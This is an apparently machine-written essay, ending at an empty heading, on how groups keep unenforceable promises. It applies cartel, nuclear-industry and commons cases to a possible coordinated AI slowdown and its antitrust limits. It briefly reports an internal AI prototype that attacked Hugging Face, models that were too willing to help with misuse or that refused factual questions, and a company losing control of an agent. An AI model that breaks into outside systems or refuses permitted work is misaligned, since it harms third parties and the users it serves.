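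Edwards and Ogilvie, in *Contract Enforcement, Institutions, and Social Capital* (2012), reject Greif's account. They argue that none of his examples shows that a coalition existed, and that the traders enforced agreements with agents through courts, with help from a smaller network of trusted associates. Greif replies that he never denied the use of courts, but he finds that at most six documents in a collection of 745 record trade disputes in court. Edwards and Ogilvie answer that the synagogue mostly kept papers in Hebrew script, so cases from Muslim courts would be missing.

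The count of court documents therefore can't show how much the traders relied on the law. Later work doesn't simply choose between the two accounts. *Making Reputation Work* (Goldberg, 2011) finds that the business community did use reputation to enforce agreements, though not in the way Greif proposed. *Contract Governance in Small-World Networks* (Bernstein, 2019) uses over 200 letters to develop an explanation based on the structure of the traders' network. The case is good evidence that the traders put a lot of effort into finding out how others behaved, but only weak evidence that merchants can do without courts.

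### Nuclear operators and chemical companies

Diamond dealers and medieval merchants mostly promised to pay debts or deliver goods, and the victim of a breach had a reason to complain. When a company breaks a safety promise, there may be no victim for years. Two American industries each made safety promises after a disaster but set up very different ways of checking them.

The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in March 1979 threatened every company that owned a reactor, including those with good safety records, because another accident anywhere could have turned the public and the government against them all. By the end of the year they had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). The political scientist Joseph Rees studied it in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), whose title refers to the companies' dependence on one another's safety.

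About every two years, INPO sends a team to each plant for roughly two weeks. The team includes experienced staff from other companies' plants, who can recognize a badly run control room. INPO rates the plant from 1, the best, to 5. It doesn't publish the ratings, which encourages staff to speak openly, but it has shown them to the chief executives at an annual meeting. An executive whose plant did badly had to face colleagues who could suffer for that plant's mistakes. The industry's mutual insurer also considers the ratings when it sets premiums.

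The Nuclear Regulatory Commission backs this peer pressure with its power to close plants. At Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania, INPO had criticised the operator, Philadelphia Electric, for years with little effect. In March 1987 the commission shut the plant after learning that control room staff had been sleeping on duty. INPO then sent the operator a scathing report, and the operator's top executives soon left. Rees's account suggests that embarrassment in front of colleagues was not enough to change a company determined to ignore it, but became much more powerful once the regulator had acted.

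The industry's safety record improved. Unplanned automatic shutdowns fell from about seven per reactor in 1980 to less than one a year by the late 1990s. INPO can't be credited with all of this improvement, because the regulator also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island and there was no comparable group of American reactors outside INPO. INPO and the regulator also both missed years of corrosion at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, where workers found in 2002 that acid had eaten a large hole in the reactor's steel lid.

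In 1984 a gas leak at a chemical plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. In 1988 the American chemical industry's main trade association adopted a programme called Responsible Care, which had begun in Canada. The association's members signed a set of principles and agreed to follow codes on preventing pollution, running plants safely and other matters. Each company reported on its own progress, and nobody from outside checked the reports. In the first decade the association did not expel any company for falling short.

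Andrew King and Michael Lenox tested the results of the Responsible Care programme in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000). They used government data on toxic emissions from about 3,600 plants between 1987 and 1996, adjusted for how toxic each chemical was, and compared each plant with others of similar size in the same line of business. Emissions fell across the industry, but members of the programme improved more slowly than non-members. Companies that polluted more than others in their sector were more likely to join. The programme may have attracted them because it improved their image without forcing them to change.

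Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger reached a similar conclusion in *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* (2013). They estimated that between 1988 and 2001, membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 16 percent compared with similar plants outside the programme. In a companion study, however, they found that membership reduced industrial accidents by more than two-thirds. Companies may have followed the unchecked codes where doing so also protected them, since an explosion can damage a company's own plant and kill its own workers, whereas much of the harm from pollution falls on other people.

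From the mid-2000s, the association required members to be certified through audits by outside firms. It also began to publish figures on members' performance. A company could no longer stay in good standing just by rating itself well. But the auditors mainly check whether a company has a proper system for managing safety and pollution, not whether its emissions are below a fixed limit. The studies described here use data from before certification, so they cannot show whether it reduced pollution.

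The two industries differed in more than outside checks. INPO had around fifty member companies, all running similar plants. In its early years they were mostly local monopolies that did not compete for customers, so they could show each other their problems without losing sales. Chemical companies were more numerous, made different products and often competed. An accident at one chemical company also threatened the others less directly. INPO's members had stronger reasons to comply as well as better monitoring, and the comparison cannot separate the effects of the two. Still, Responsible Care is strong evidence that a promise made in response to a shared danger can achieve little if nobody checks that it is kept.

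### Cartels, which cannot go to court

Cartel agreements are the hardest of these to keep because the members are competitors and the agreements are usually illegal. Each member can gain by secretly selling more than agreed, members who are cheated can't sue, and any written record might help to convict them all. AI developers who agreed to hold back would face a similar temptation to cheat, though their agreement would have a different purpose.

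Margaret Levenstein and Valerie Suslow reviewed research on cartels in *What Determines Cartel Success?* (2006) and found that they lasted about five years on average, though many collapsed within a year and others survived for more than ten. Cheating sometimes destroyed them, but new competitors and disputes over how to adjust the agreement were bigger problems. The most successful cartels had organisations that could monitor members and revise the terms when conditions changed. These figures come only from cartels known to investigators or historians, and the best-hidden ones may have behaved differently.

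In *Breaking Up Is Hard to Do* (2011), Levenstein and Suslow examined 81 international cartels. Cartels lasted longer if they had a plan for compensating members when sales shifted between them. Under such a plan, a company that had sold more than its quota might buy goods from one that had sold less. Cartels that retaliated against suspected cheats were more likely to break up. Some may have retaliated because they were already in trouble, so the retaliation may not have caused the breakup. Still, the result fits the theory of false alarms, in which punishment costs members money even when it works.

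One of the longest-lived cartels on record used an outside monitor. European producers of organic peroxides, chemicals used to make plastics, colluded from 1971 until 1999. The European Commission found that a Zurich consulting firm, AC-Treuhand, had organised their meetings, kept their secret agreement in its safe and audited their sales figures. The companies had known each other for decades and were taking a serious legal risk together, yet they paid a third party to check that nobody was cheating.

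The best inside record of a cartel comes from the Sugar Institute, which 14 companies with nearly all of America's cane sugar refining capacity set up in 1927. David Genesove and Wallace Mullin read notes of its weekly meetings for *Rules, Communication, and Collusion* (2001). The institute required refiners to announce their prices and terms publicly and offer them to every customer, but it didn't fix prices or output directly. It also banned many special arrangements that could have hidden a discount. These rules made business practices more uniform, so secret price cuts were easier to notice.

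At the meetings, refiners decided how the rules applied to new situations. A company planning something that might look like cheating could explain it to the others first. The refiners also investigated accusations before deciding what to do. Some still cheated, but the others usually limited their response, for example by matching the particular concession, and the agreement survived. Because the refiners could talk and look at evidence, they had less need for the price wars in Green and Porter's model.

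The arrangement lasted until the Supreme Court ruled against its main practices in 1936. It raised prices for customers, who had no say in it. The methods that help competitors keep an agreement with each other work just as well when the agreement harms everyone else.

### When little formal monitoring was enough

In *Governing the Commons* (1990), Elinor Ostrom compared groups of farmers, herders and fishers that had managed a shared resource themselves for a long time with groups that had failed. The successful groups usually had clear limits on who could use the resource, rules that suited local conditions, and a way for users to change those rules. They also had monitors who were users or answered to users, penalties that started small and grew with repeated offences, and easy ways to settle disputes. Michael Cox and colleagues (2010) reviewed 91 studies and found moderate or strong support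 for most of these principles.

In many of Ostrom's cases, monitoring took almost no extra effort because people did it in the course of their work. Where farmers take turns using an irrigation canal, the next farmer wants to start on time and so watches for anyone who takes too long. In the Swiss village of Törbel, a rule dating from 1517 let families graze only as many cows on the shared summer pasture as they could feed through the winter, and anyone could check by counting the cows.

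The groups in this section differed in how easily members could discover cheating, how much one betrayal could gain and how much it could cost:

| Group | How members learned of cheating | Gain from one betrayal | Likely penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond dealers | Gossip, arbitration and posted pictures | A parcel of stones | Exclusion from exchanges worldwide |
| Maghribi traders | Letters, and sometimes courts | One cargo, or part of its price | Loss of business with other traders |
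| Nuclear operators | Inspections by peers | Savings on upkeep and training | Embarrassment, higher premiums or closure |
| Responsible Care before certification | Companies' reports on themselves | Savings on pollution control | Almost none |
| Sugar refiners | Open prices and weekly meetings | Some extra sales | Others matched the discount |
| Irrigation farmers | The next farmer in line | Some extra water | A small fine and a bad name |

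Having few members helps a group keep its agreements, because each member can keep track of the others and suffers noticeably when one cheats, but it is not essential. The Diamond Dealers Club had 2,000 members and made up for its size by circulating information. Levenstein and Suslow found no simple relationship between a cartel's success and how concentrated its industry was.

Repeated dealings matter more, because they give members something to lose. A dealer about to retire, or a company about to go bankrupt, has less to lose from a damaged reputation than one with decades of business ahead. A group that controls who joins can also choose members with a long future in the trade, but it may have no ties to the newcomers who later matter most, as happened in the diamond trade.

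How much formal monitoring the groups needed depended most on how visible their members' conduct was. A seller knows when a buyer has not paid, so no one else has to check. But an outsider can't see whether a reactor's operators follow their procedures, and a chemical company can quietly spend less on pollution control, so someone has to inspect them. The sugar refiners could make cheating visible by simplifying their business.

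These arrangements also work only if a single betrayal brings a modest gain. A refiner that gave a secret discount gained a few customers until the others matched it, and then the cartel could carry on. None of these groups had to deter a breach that might put one member permanently ahead of all the others, so whether the leading AI developers could copy them depends heavily on how much one breach could gain. In the diamond example, a $600,000 bond would not protect a $1 million parcel, however quickly gossip spread, and the seller would have to hand over fewer stones at a time or ask for cash.

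Exclusion works only if it hurts the cheat and does little harm to everyone else. Diamond dealers lost little by refusing to deal with a cheat because they could easily find another buyer. If the cheat is the only supplier of something the others need, they may carry on dealing with it. INPO's members could hardly have excluded Philadelphia Electric from the industry, and an accident at its plant would have harmed them whether it was a member or not. They had to rely on persuasion and on a regulator that had the power to close the plant.

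Scholars have studied these trades mostly because they lasted, which makes informal enforcement look more reliable than it probably is. Merchants whose trust broke down early left fewer letters, and fewer books have been written about them. Even among the trades that lasted, almost none relied on promises alone. In most, members monitored each other constantly and cheaply, through gossip, counting or shared meetings, and paid for inspectors or auditors when they could not learn enough that way.

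## Whether the leading AI developers are a close-knit group

In trades where people kept promises with little formal monitoring, members heard quickly about misconduct, could punish it easily and gained only a little from any one betrayal. The leading AI developers know a good deal about each other, but they have few ways to punish a cheat, and one of them could gain more from a single successful breach than from years of its rivals' goodwill.

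### Few firms and much shared staff

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei published his call to slow down. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI, the successor to Elon Musk's xAI, publicly agreed with him the same day, as Huamani (2026) reported in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*. These four people could speak for much of the AI frontier, a far smaller group than the New York diamond club, which had 2,000 members.

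Their employees also know each other. At least eight of the first 20 signatories listed on the *Pacing the Frontier* website had previously worked for a rival company that also appears there. John Schulman, for example, co-founded OpenAI and moved to Anthropic before joining Thinking Machines. The venture capital firm SignalFire found in 2025 that engineers were eight times as likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic as to move the other way. California law makes such moves easier by voiding most contracts that would stop an employee from joining a competitor.

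Recruits from a rival help a company judge how trustworthy that rival is, but they are less useful for catching a violation. An engineer who left in March knows nothing about a training run that began in May, and trade secret law forbids engineers from sharing much of what they do know.

Some people who leave also speak publicly. When Jan Leike resigned as OpenAI's head of alignment in May 2024, he wrote that safety had "taken a back seat to shiny products". Another safety researcher left a few months later and warned that even a responsible lab would have to speed up if others cut corners. Felstead (2026) recounts both cases in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*. Until May 2024, OpenAI's exit agreements threatened some former employees with the loss of their shares if they criticised the company. Former employees' warnings have also mostly concerned a company's culture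 and priorities, so rivals learned which companies to worry about but not whether any had broken a specific promise.

### What the companies have done together

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, in 2023. In March 2025 it announced that all its members, who by then included Amazon and Meta but not xAI, had agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities. Members have a selfish reason to do this, since someone who tricks one company's model into helping with a cyberattack may try the same trick on another's. But the exchanges are private, so outsiders can't tell how promptly members warn each other.

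In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran safety tests on each other's models and published the results. Anthropic found that two of OpenAI's models were too willing to help with simulated misuse. OpenAI found that Anthropic's models often refused to answer factual questions rather than risk a mistake. Each company let a competitor publish its faults, which took some trust. But they tested only models already on sale, and anyone could have tested much the same models without permission. Felstead suggests this may be because work on unreleased models would have attracted regulators. That same summer, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's general access to Claude, accusing OpenAI of breaking the terms of service, but said it would still allow safety testing.

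The largest sign of a shared community is *Pacing the Frontier*, the July 2026 statement. Tyler Johnston, who runs an AI watchdog group, said that so much agreement was striking in an industry with many bitter rivalries (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). But the signatories asked the US government to support new tools for slowing AI development and made no commitments to each other. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network said that the many signatories he had spoken to wanted the option of a pause but not a pause itself.

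Signing required little of the signatories, so by Kydd's test it is weak evidence of what they would sacrifice. It may still have been useful. Schulman wrote that he signed partly because the statement "helps establish common knowledge" about the possible need for coordination. If companies would prefer to hold back together and only distrust stops them, knowing that a rival's chief scientist shares the worry should reduce that distrust. But only a few signatories, such as Amodei, control their companies' budgets.

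Employees could put pressure on a company that broke its word, because good researchers are scarce and can leave. In November 2023, more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to quit to bring back Sam Altman, whom the board had dismissed for not being candid with it. Staff can evidently force a frontier company to change course, but they would not necessarily use that power to enforce restraint.

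### Feuds, secrecy and the value of a lead

Several of the companies grew out of quarrels. Amodei and other founders of Anthropic left OpenAI partly over disagreements about safety. Musk helped found OpenAI, later left its board, and sued it in 2024. Fortune (2025) reported that his companies sued Apple and OpenAI in August 2025, alleging that the two had worked together to thwart competition in AI. xAI also accused OpenAI of stealing trade secrets, partly by hiring its engineers. A judge dismissed that case in February 2026, according to Sustainable Tech Partner. Staff moves, which spread information between companies, can therefore also cause disputes between them.

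Rivals who feud can still reach an agreement. Ellickson's ranchers did not need to like each other to cooperate, and Murphy (2026) reported in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk Back Anthropic CEO's Call to Slow AI Development* that Musk and Altman both backed Amodei's call. But a company that already thinks its rival is dishonest is more likely to mistake an accident for cheating and less likely to settle the matter with a phone call.

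Punishing a cheat would be difficult too. Diamond dealers could all stop trading with a thief, but AI developers sell mostly to the public and need little from each other. Google is one exception, because it owns part of Anthropic and rents it chips. It can see how much of its computing Anthropic uses and could in principle withhold it, though it would lose a large customer. Companies that cut off a cheat together might also break the law. In 1941 the Supreme Court condemned a guild of dress designers whose members refused to supply shops that sold copied designs. The guild had audited its members' books and fined those who broke its rules, which is roughly what a self-policing group of AI developers would have to do.

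Much of the conduct that matters is also hidden from outsiders. OpenAI described one of the models that broke into Hugging Face in 2026 as "an internal-only research prototype" that it never intended to release. Rivals learned of this model because it attacked another company. They would not have had that clue if it had stayed within OpenAI's own systems.

The leading developers are close enough in capability that a hidden advantage could change who is ahead. According to Stanford's AI Index, the scores of the two best models on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare models' answers, differed by 0.7 percent in early 2025, down from 4.9 percent a year earlier. These rankings cover only released models, and the gap between the companies' internal models could be larger or smaller.

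Bernstein's reputation bond gives a rough way to compare what a developer would gain and lose by cheating. Suppose rivals' goodwill is worth $1 billion a year to a developer, through easier hiring and shared warnings. At a discount rate of 10 percent, the bond is worth $10 billion. Suppose also that a secret training run would raise the developer's chance of lasting leadership by five percentage points, and that leadership is worth $500 billion more than second place. The run is worth $25 billion, so even the certain loss of the whole bond would not deter it. Hiding an embarrassing incident might save the same developer $100 million. If exposure cost it a tenth of its bond, a 10 percent chance of being found out would be enough to deter it. Nobody knows the real figures, but the secret run is probably far more tempting than hiding an incident.

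Planned share offerings could make AI companies more tempted to break agreements, because investors who pay high prices expect rapid growth. Reuters reported in October 2025 that OpenAI was preparing an offering that might value it at up to $1 trillion, and Anthropic has been preparing one too. But a listed company that lies to investors about its safety practices risks prosecution for fraud, which might make its public promises a little more reliable.

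The group's membership is also unstable. xAI started in 2023 and was running a cluster of 100,000 AI chips by September 2024. Levenstein and Suslow found that new competitors caused cartels more trouble than cheating did, and a pause by today's leaders would give newcomers time to catch up.

Chinese developers have almost none of these ties. The research group Epoch AI estimated in early 2026 that Chinese models had trailed American ones by seven months on average since 2023. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, argues that making the risks very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead. If Lifland is right, even perfect trust among American companies would not give them enough time, though it might if a few extra months of safety work would help a lot.

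### How antitrust law favours vague promises

If A and B paused together and a customer sued them, the court would first ask whether they had made an agreement, because Section 1 of the Sherman Act does not cover a decision that one company makes alone. The customer wouldn't need a contract to prove an agreement. In *Interstate Circuit v. United States* (1939), a cinema chain sent eight film distributors the same letter proposing new restrictions, and each could see that the others had received it. The distributors complied, and the Supreme Court held that knowing of the invitation to act together and taking part was enough to establish an agreement.

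If the court found an agreement, it would next decide how to judge it. Courts weigh the benefits and harms of most agreements between competitors, an approach called the rule of reason. But Felstead warns that judges who saw the pause as a limit on output would treat it as illegal in itself, or "per se", and refuse to hear any justification.

A court could find a pause illegal even under the rule of reason. In 1978 a society of engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would endanger public safety. The Supreme Court called this argument "nothing less than a frontal assault" on the basic policy of the Sherman Act. Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient with AI, since the people at risk from a catastrophe are mostly not the companies' customers. To find out, the companies might have to face years of litigation and possibly pay three times their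 customers' losses. State attorneys general could also sue, regardless of the federal government's position.

Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett have proposed a pause that works in steps. Developers test their models for dangerous capabilities. If a model fails, its developer stops work on it and notifies the others, who stop work on similar models until someone has found a remedy. Felstead's analysis implies that the legal risk depends on how firmly the companies bind themselves:

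| Form of the pause | What makes it credible | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|---|
| Each company decides for itself | Its word and public pressure | Low |
| Each company signs separately with a shared auditor | The auditor's tests and power to trigger a pause | Moderate |
| The companies sign a joint agreement | Commitments, notices, checks and penalties | High |
| A statute requires it | Government enforcement | Very low |

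Without a statute exempting the agreement from antitrust law, anything that helps one developer trust another also helps a plaintiff suing them. A written commitment shows that the companies agreed, and their notices to each other show that they carried the agreement out. Inspection reports record how much each company held back and when. Penalties suggest that the companies considered the restraint binding. Courts also generally refuse to enforce contracts that unlawfully restrain trade, so a developer that was cheated could not recover its losses.

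On 18 September 2026, four paying users of AI chatbots filed a proposed class action against Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google, Huamani reported. They claimed that Amodei's essay and the other leaders' replies amounted to an illegal agreement that would make subscriptions less valuable, and cited the employees' July statement as an early step. They did not object to any company slowing down by itself. Their case looks weak, because the AI leaders had mostly expressed a shared opinion, while the film distributors in *Interstate Circuit* had changed their terms. But a lawyer advising one of these companies would notice that public agreement was enough to attract a suit.

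The safest course is to make a promise alone or to keep it vague. OpenAI made a vague promise in its charter to stop competing with, and start assisting, a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that comes close to building artificial general intelligence first. Felstead thinks that keeping this promise could itself create an unlawful agreement, since the other project would have to accept the help. He also notes that the charter gives no measurable test of when the promise applies, so a rival would struggle to show that OpenAI had broken it.

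In November 2026 Anthropic made a more exact promise on its own. After training each model that advances the frontier, it will wait 14 days before using that model for research on improving future ones. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) calls the offer inadequate. Even over six generations of models, the pauses would total only 12 weeks. A small first step could still build trust if rivals could verify it, but they can't see which model Anthropic's researchers are using. Outside evaluators could check, and Anthropic could admit them without an agreement with its competitors.

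### Proposed remedies and the case against a broad exemption

Amodei asked the government for a narrow waiver covering "certain kinds of safety conversations". Felstead prefers to adapt existing laws. One of these laws already requires courts to judge joint research under the rule of reason and can limit damages to the actual loss, but it excludes agreements to restrict output. Congress could extend that law to cover temporary restrictions tied to a specific danger. It could also copy a 2015 law that lets companies share information about cyber threats without breaking antitrust law. In *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*, Schnabel and Crane (2026) support a bill to protect legitimate joint work on AI security. Gold (2026) reports in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* that senators tried to put a narrow exemption into the annual defence bill.

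Other lawyers think the companies need less help. Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing law leaves more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests. The antitrust experts quoted in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) mostly opposed an exemption but welcomed official guidance. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024, though they have since opened an inquiry into the subject. A company can also ask the department for a business review letter stating whether officials intend to challenge a specific plan. Neither guidance nor a letter stops a customer from suing, so neither would have prevented the September class action.

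The companies approached Congress and regulators about a broad antitrust exemption for a coordinated slowdown, which goes further than a waiver for conversations, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. The administration's term implies that the leaders want to keep smaller rivals out. Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reports that FTC chair Andrew Ferguson doubted the sincerity of companies that ask for regulation and an antitrust exemption at the same time. Senator Josh Hawley said there was "no world" in which he would agree to an exemption.

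There are reasons for caution besides bad motives. One expert on the Chamber's panel noted that industries have long used safety as cover for anticompetitive standards. Another feared that if regulators could excuse harm to competition for the sake of safety, they would soon excuse it for other political goals. Felstead wants coordination to be easier but opposes general immunity because the AI industry is already concentrated. The Sugar Institute's history supports these concerns, since its refiners used open communication and careful dispute resolution to raise prices.

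A broad exemption would let A and B sign an agreement but would not help either check whether the other was keeping it. A narrow exemption could do both if the government approved only pauses that addressed a defined danger and had an end date and an outside monitor. These conditions would give customers some protection against a disguised cartel and the companies some protection against each other.

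### Promises that these ties could support

Trust among the developers is most likely to be enough when breaking a promise gains little and someone would probably notice:

| Promise | How rivals might learn of a breach | Gain from breaking it | Are existing ties enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use a common format for incident reports | They see the report | Almost none | Yes |
| Report incidents that harm outsiders | The victim speaks up | Less embarrassment | Probably |
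| Warn of a dangerous capability | They find it in their own models later | Secrecy about progress | Often |
| Report incidents that stay inside the company | An employee talks | Less embarrassment, more secrecy | Only partly |
| Keep the newest model out of AI research for a time | They may never learn | Faster research | No |
| Limit training runs or pause | A leak or a new release, perhaps months later | Possibly a lasting lead | No |

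Sharing warnings about dangerous capabilities suits a close-knit group. If company B finds that its new model can help an amateur make a pathogen and keeps quiet, company A may well find the same ability in its own model a few months later and wonder why B said nothing. The companies can also build the habit gradually, because A loses little by sending one warning that B fails to return. However, rivals can learn from a detailed warning how far ahead the sender is. Companies would probably share more if they could describe the hazard and the safeguard without describing the model.

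Incidents that stay inside a company are harder to share. The nuclear operators could discuss such problems because few of them competed for customers. An AI developer that admits to losing control of an agent could lose business to the competitor it has just informed. It would be tempted to report minor incidents and hide the worst ones, and its rivals would have trouble telling whether a company that reported no serious incidents was safe or hiding them.

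The same modest promises also carry the least antitrust risk. Companies can share a warning without limiting anyone's output, provided they do not discuss prices or release plans. A cap on training runs carries the greatest legal risk and offers the largest reward for cheating, so the companies would need both a change in the law and a way to check on each other.

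## How AI companies have kept promises that no one could enforce

Antitrust law is most tolerant of promises that are vague or that a company makes alone, and AI companies have made many of both kinds. In 2023 they promised the White House that they would take a list of safety measures. At a summit in Seoul in 2024 they promised to publish safety policies, and in September 2026 six of them signed an accord with President Trump. When the companies made these promises, no government set a penalty for breaking them. The record therefore gives some idea of how reliably AI companies keep promises when little besides their reputation gives them a reason to.

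### The White House commitments of 2023

On 21 July 2023, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight commitments to the Biden administration. Eight more companies joined in September, and Apple followed in July 2024. Among other things, they promised to attack their own models to find dangers (known as red-teaming), share information about risks, and protect their model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who steals the weights can run the model without paying to train it, so poor security at one company could undo a slowdown even if every company kept to it.

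The commitments were loosely worded. Ee and O'Brien pointed out in *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context* that the companies did not explain how red-teaming results would affect decisions to release a model. A company could find a serious danger and release the model anyway without breaking its word.

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) assessed all 16 companies in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, a study for the AIES conference on AI, ethics and society. They split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company has a programme to detect insider threats. They searched documents that each company had published by the end of 2024, and gave a point for a question only if they found enough evidence. Two researchers scored everything independently and agreed 76 percent of the time, and the whole team discussed the rest.

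The 16 companies averaged 53 percent. The first seven signatories averaged 69 percent, and the eight that joined in September 2023 averaged 44.6 percent. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent, and Apple lowest, at 13 percent. The average for protecting model weights was 17 percent, and 11 companies scored zero.

These scores measure what companies published, which may differ from what they did. Apart from one commitment on public reporting, the companies had not promised to document their compliance, but they scored zero wherever they published nothing. A company that did 25 of the 30 things but documented only 14 would score 47 percent, less than a company that did 15 and documented them all. The problem is probably worst for weight security, because a company that describes its defences in detail may help thieves. Some of the companies that scored zero also build few models of their own.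 The 17 percent is therefore weak evidence that the weights were unprotected, though rivals had very little published evidence that they were protected.

Other scores are probably too generous. Wang and colleagues gave credit for useful steps even when a company also undermined the commitment. Fourteen companies scored 100 percent on marking AI-generated audio and images, many because they made no models that produce either. All 16 got the point for reporting what their models can do, which companies want customers to know anyway. Much of the list was shallow in the sense that Downs and colleagues use for treaties. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies report afterwards whether a commitment changed their behaviour, since the scores don't measure this.

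### The Seoul commitments of 2024

The promises made in Seoul were more demanding. Sixteen organisations signed in May 2024, and four joined later. Each agreed to publish a framework defining which risks it would consider intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risks below that level. The law firm Freshfields notes that the signatories had to publish their thresholds before a follow-up summit in France in early 2025.

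Anyone can check whether a company has published a safety framework. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already had frameworks when they signed, and Meta, Microsoft and Amazon published theirs shortly before or during the French summit in February 2025. By March, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, listed twelve companies in its tracker *Frontier AI Safety Policies*. Six signatories had published nothing: 01.AI, Inflection, MiniMax, Mistral, Zhipu and the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung had covered only AI that runs on its devices.

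Little changed after that. In November 2025, eight of the twenty signatories, including all three Chinese ones, still had no framework, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025). A month later, METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* still counted only twelve companies with one. In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, published its *AI Safety Index* (2026), with grades from seven outside experts. The index still urged Mistral and Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) to publish a full framework.

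Two-fifths of the signatories missed the deadline to publish a framework, which any outsider could easily check. Perfect monitoring did not help, because there was no penalty for breaking the promise. However, every leading American developer published a framework, and some of the eight signatories that didn't may have had less to write about because they don't build frontier models.

A company can also have a framework that promises little. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) used 65 weighted criteria to compare the twelve documents with risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34 percent, Cohere scored lowest with 8 percent, and the median was 18 percent. The standard is hard for a young industry to meet, but a company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion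 would have scored 54 percent.

Most of the companies used phrases like "may consider" for important steps such as pausing development, and they often left it unclear who would decide. If a company promises only to consider a pause, a rival can never show that the company broke its promise.

Stelling and colleagues graded the documents but did not assess the companies' conduct. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) notes that outsiders often cannot tell whether companies follow their frameworks. By May 2025, Anthropic and the Emirati company G42 had promised to commission outside reviews of their compliance. Anthropic's reviewers are supposed to check roughly once a year whether the company followed its main procedures, but not whether the results were safe.

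### Promises that depend on rivals

A mutual slowdown consists of promises that depend on what rivals do, and several companies have made such promises. The oldest is OpenAI's promise, in its 2018 charter, to assist a safer project that is ahead. The charter, preserved in the policy archive ETO AGORA, suggests that this would typically apply once the other project had a better-than-even chance of success within two years. OpenAI never invoked the clause. In April 2026 Altman published a new document, *Our principles*, which did not mention stepping aside, as Euronews (2026) pointed out. In it, OpenAI does promise to be open about how its principles change.

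Other clauses allow a company to do less if its rivals are careless. In April 2025 OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework, the policy it uses to judge whether a model is too dangerous. Fortune (2025) reported that the company had previously ruled out releasing any model above "medium risk". It would now release a "high risk" model with suitable safeguards, and would consider releasing a "critical risk" one if a rival already had. OpenAI said it would loosen its requirements only after confirming that the risks had changed and that doing so would not add meaningfully to them. It would also announce the change and keep its safeguards "more protective", but OpenAI itself would judge whether it had met these conditions.

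In its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, Anthropic promised to pause if it could not make its models safe enough, but a footnote contained a similar clause. Williams and Freund write in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the first version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions only in an extreme emergency, such as a reckless actor about to cause a global catastrophe. From October 2024, Anthropic could loosen them if another developer was about to pass one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent safeguards.

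Anthropic dropped that promise on 24 February 2026. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told Time that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to PC Gamer. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, argues that if one developer paused while others went on without strong safeguards, the least careful developers would set the pace. Anthropic admits that this had not yet happened. The current policy separates what Anthropic will do regardless of others, such as keeping its existing protections against biological weapons, from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

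The policy also includes two promises to delay developing and deploying "highly capable" models, roughly those that could automate AI research or speed it up dramatically. Both promises depend on what rivals do.

| Policy | If rivals ... | ... the company |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's charter, 2018 | include a safety-conscious project close to artificial general intelligence | stops competing with it and helps |
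| OpenAI's framework, April 2025 | release a high-risk system without comparable safeguards | may loosen its own requirements |
| Anthropic's policy, October 2024 to February 2026 | are about to pass a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards | may lower its own safeguards |
| Anthropic's policy, July 2026 | are clearly not close to a highly capable model | delays as needed until it can strongly argue that the risk is contained, or loses its lead |
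| Anthropic's policy, July 2026 | all have strong safeguards for such models | matches them, and delays if necessary |

The clauses that let a company loosen its safeguards in response to a rival resemble retaliation in the prisoner's dilemma, but they are a poor deterrent. A careless developer has little to fear from a rival becoming less careful too, and the extra risk falls on everyone. If every company has such a clause, the least careful one can release all the others from their promises. Stelling and colleagues warn that measuring risk against competitors could weaken standards across the industry in this way.

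Anthropic's two promises to delay avoid this problem, but neither applies in the most likely situation, where several developers are closely matched and one of them has weak safeguards. Anthropic says it would still "strongly consider" a pause in that situation, but no rival can hold it to such wording. It also expects that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in. Better monitoring of its rivals would therefore make Anthropic's own promises more likely to take effect and its rivals' promises more credible.

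### Changing a promise instead of breaking it

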